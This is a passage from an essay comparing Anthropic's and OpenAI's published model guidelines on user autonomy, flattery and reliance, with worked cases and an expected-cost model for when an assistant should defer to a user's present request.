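One worry about having an assistant follow the norms of a role is who decides those norms. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and advocacy for patients while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment, although both follow the same basic principles of medical ethics. These professions have long debated their norms and have still got some badly wrong. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors at another American hospital in the late 1970s,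 97% preferred to tell them. An assistant that had learned the role of a good doctor in 1961 would have deceived patients who had cancer, and this would have been consistent with the norms it had learned.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that all the people affected should negotiate the standards, which can differ between systems. Such negotiation is attractive but hard to organize, and for now companies write most of the standards themselves. Li cites a 2024 study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and some of their rules differed from the developers'. She also warns that taking part requires time and institutions that some communities lack, so negotiation could entrench the inequalities it is meant to correct.

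### What the developers have written

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models and is used directly in training them. OpenAI's Model Spec is older and has changed more often. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission about the new version.

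In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the new passages on what users want. The table compares these and other parts of OpenAI's guidance with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | Interpret them "neither too literally nor too liberally" | A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where it is most needed |
| Deeper goals | Attend to "final goals" and long-term flourishing, without assuming too much about what a user "really" wants | Raise what the user may have overlooked, but don't privately decide what someone "really" wants |
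| Reliance | Acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection" | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance (section added in October 2025) |
| Flattery | "Corrosive" | Don't adopt a slant because the user seems to want to hear it |
| Paternalism | "Disrespectful" | A risk whenever the model substitutes its own judgment |

The two companies agree on a good deal, but differ mainly in how a model should get from a request to a deeper goal. Anthropic expects Claude to use judgment in applying a standard based on what the person would endorse. OpenAI mostly describes a procedure, in which the model points out what the user may regret, asks if necessary, and then lets the user decide. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the model may help someone reflect before sending an angry email, like the one Nora sent to the trustee, but it must not treat its prediction of that person's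 eventual view as a decision they have already made.

Anthropic discusses a case close to Leah's. It says that relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn to write it, but that the situation changes if she has said she wants to get better at the task herself, as Leah has. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", but it doesn't spell out what Claude should do when someone who wants to learn asks for the answers. A reasonable reading is that Claude should offer to work through the problems with Leah, but needn't refuse if she still wants the answers.

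OpenAI's guidance is similar but puts less weight on teaching. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Giving Leah finished answers does little for her understanding, but withholding them overrides her choice. The model can remind her that the harder option may serve her better and then let her decide.

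Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an OpenAI precedent closer to Nora's case. A user who has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should check once, then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because his rule wasn't meant to cover them. Nora's request is more like the cupcakes, assuming she made her rule for drafts. If she had written "challenge me, especially when I feel sorry for myself", her request would be more like the fondant, and the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception.

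A single check is a weak form of self-binding, because someone who confirms the exception every evening can still have dessert every evening. thezvi objects that users should be able to set a rule that takes real effort to undo. OpenAI's approach follows from a general principle in an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from a source with the same authority. That version also made as many rules as possible easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". Sugden would presumably approve of this approach. Anthropic's standard leaves more room to hold a user to her own aims, but Berlin's warning also applies to it more strongly, because Claude has to judge what she would endorse.

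Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on a single theory of which preferences count. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, appealed to a role by comparing the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". Anthropic also appeals to a role when it says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. For reliance, it considers what users would endorse on reflection, and for matters within their own lives, it considers what they choose now.

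Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new Spec drops most of its detailed style rules because style should adapt to each person, based on their feedback and context. But the model must approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular slant. Nora's thumbs-up on a compliment may be evidence about style or slant, since one rating can't show which part of the answer she liked. If she likes the friendly tone, that is style, and her ratings can properly change it. If the compliment overstates the quality of her draft, it is closer to a slant, and her ratings alone shouldn't be enough to justify it.

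Under both sets of rules, the company that wrote them makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention improvements based on public input gathered through what it calls a Collective Alignment process. This process gives outsiders some influence, but OpenAI decides which suggestions to adopt.

### The cost of getting it wrong

An assistant usually can't be sure whether a user will stand by her request, so it is worth asking what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that she will later wish the assistant had held her to her earlier aim. Wrongly overriding her costs *O*, and wrongly indulging her costs *I*. The expected cost of following the request is *pI*, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*)*O*, so following it is better when

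$$p < \frac{O}{O+I}$$

Suppose that lecturing Nora on a bad evening would do 4 units of harm if she really needed comfort, and that comforting her would do 1 unit if she didn't need it. The assistant should then comfort her unless it is more than 80% sure that she will regret it. For Leah, suppose that hints she didn't want would do 1 unit of harm, and that finished answers a week before the exam would do 3 units in lost practice. The assistant should then give her finished answers unless it is more than 25% sure that she will regret them. If the probability of regret, *p*, is 0.5 for both, the assistant should comfort Nora and give Leah hints.

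The assistant could also ask the user what she wants. If a question causes Leah a loss of 0.2 and her reply settles the matter, asking is better than giving hints, which has an expected loss of 0.5. Asking Nora whether she wants to suspend her rule might cause a loss of 0.6, because the question would seem cold at that moment. Comforting her without asking is better, since the expected loss is only 0.5.

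The invented numbers hide the philosophical dispute. Sugden would object to counting later regret as a harm at all when someone knew what she was choosing. Railton would measure both harms by what a fully informed Leah would say, and a role theorist would add the harm to her lecturer. But the approaches lead to the same recommendation for Nora, for the practical reason that if she gets only comfort this evening, she can still ask for criticism in the morning.

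Reversibility matters more for Leah. In the first week of term she has time to catch up, so the harm from wrongly indulging her might be 0.3, and the threshold rises to 77%. The same request just before the exam deserves more resistance. Refusing can also do irreversible harm, for example by causing a missed deadline. This is a reason to prefer responses that keep both options open, such as starting with a hint and promising the full answer at eleven if she still wants it.

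Companies have poor evidence about *O* and *I*. A user will notice at once when her assistant overrides her, and may press thumbs down or cancel her subscription. If it wrongly indulges her, she may not notice until the exam, if ever, and won't necessarily blame the assistant. A company that estimates *O* and *I* from complaints will therefore tend to set *I* too low.

The company that develops an assistant also has a financial interest in which preferences count. Deferring to users' present choices lets it supply whatever keeps them coming back and call this respect for their freedom. Appealing to what users would want on reflection can be profitable too. A company could keep Leah in a long tutoring session, or save computing costs by giving her a hint instead of ten worked solutions, and in either case say that she will be grateful. It will probably favour tutoring if it sells to universities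 and finished answers if it sells to students. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success, and that success as central to its mission, in the same document that warns against optimizing for engagement.

The wording of a rule is weak evidence of whose interests it serves. Stronger evidence would be whether a company applies the rule when doing so costs it money, for example by honouring a user's request to be turned away after midnight as readily as a request for daily reminders. Companies could also publish how often their assistants hold users to earlier instructions, how often users then insist, and whether those users are glad of the outcome a month later.
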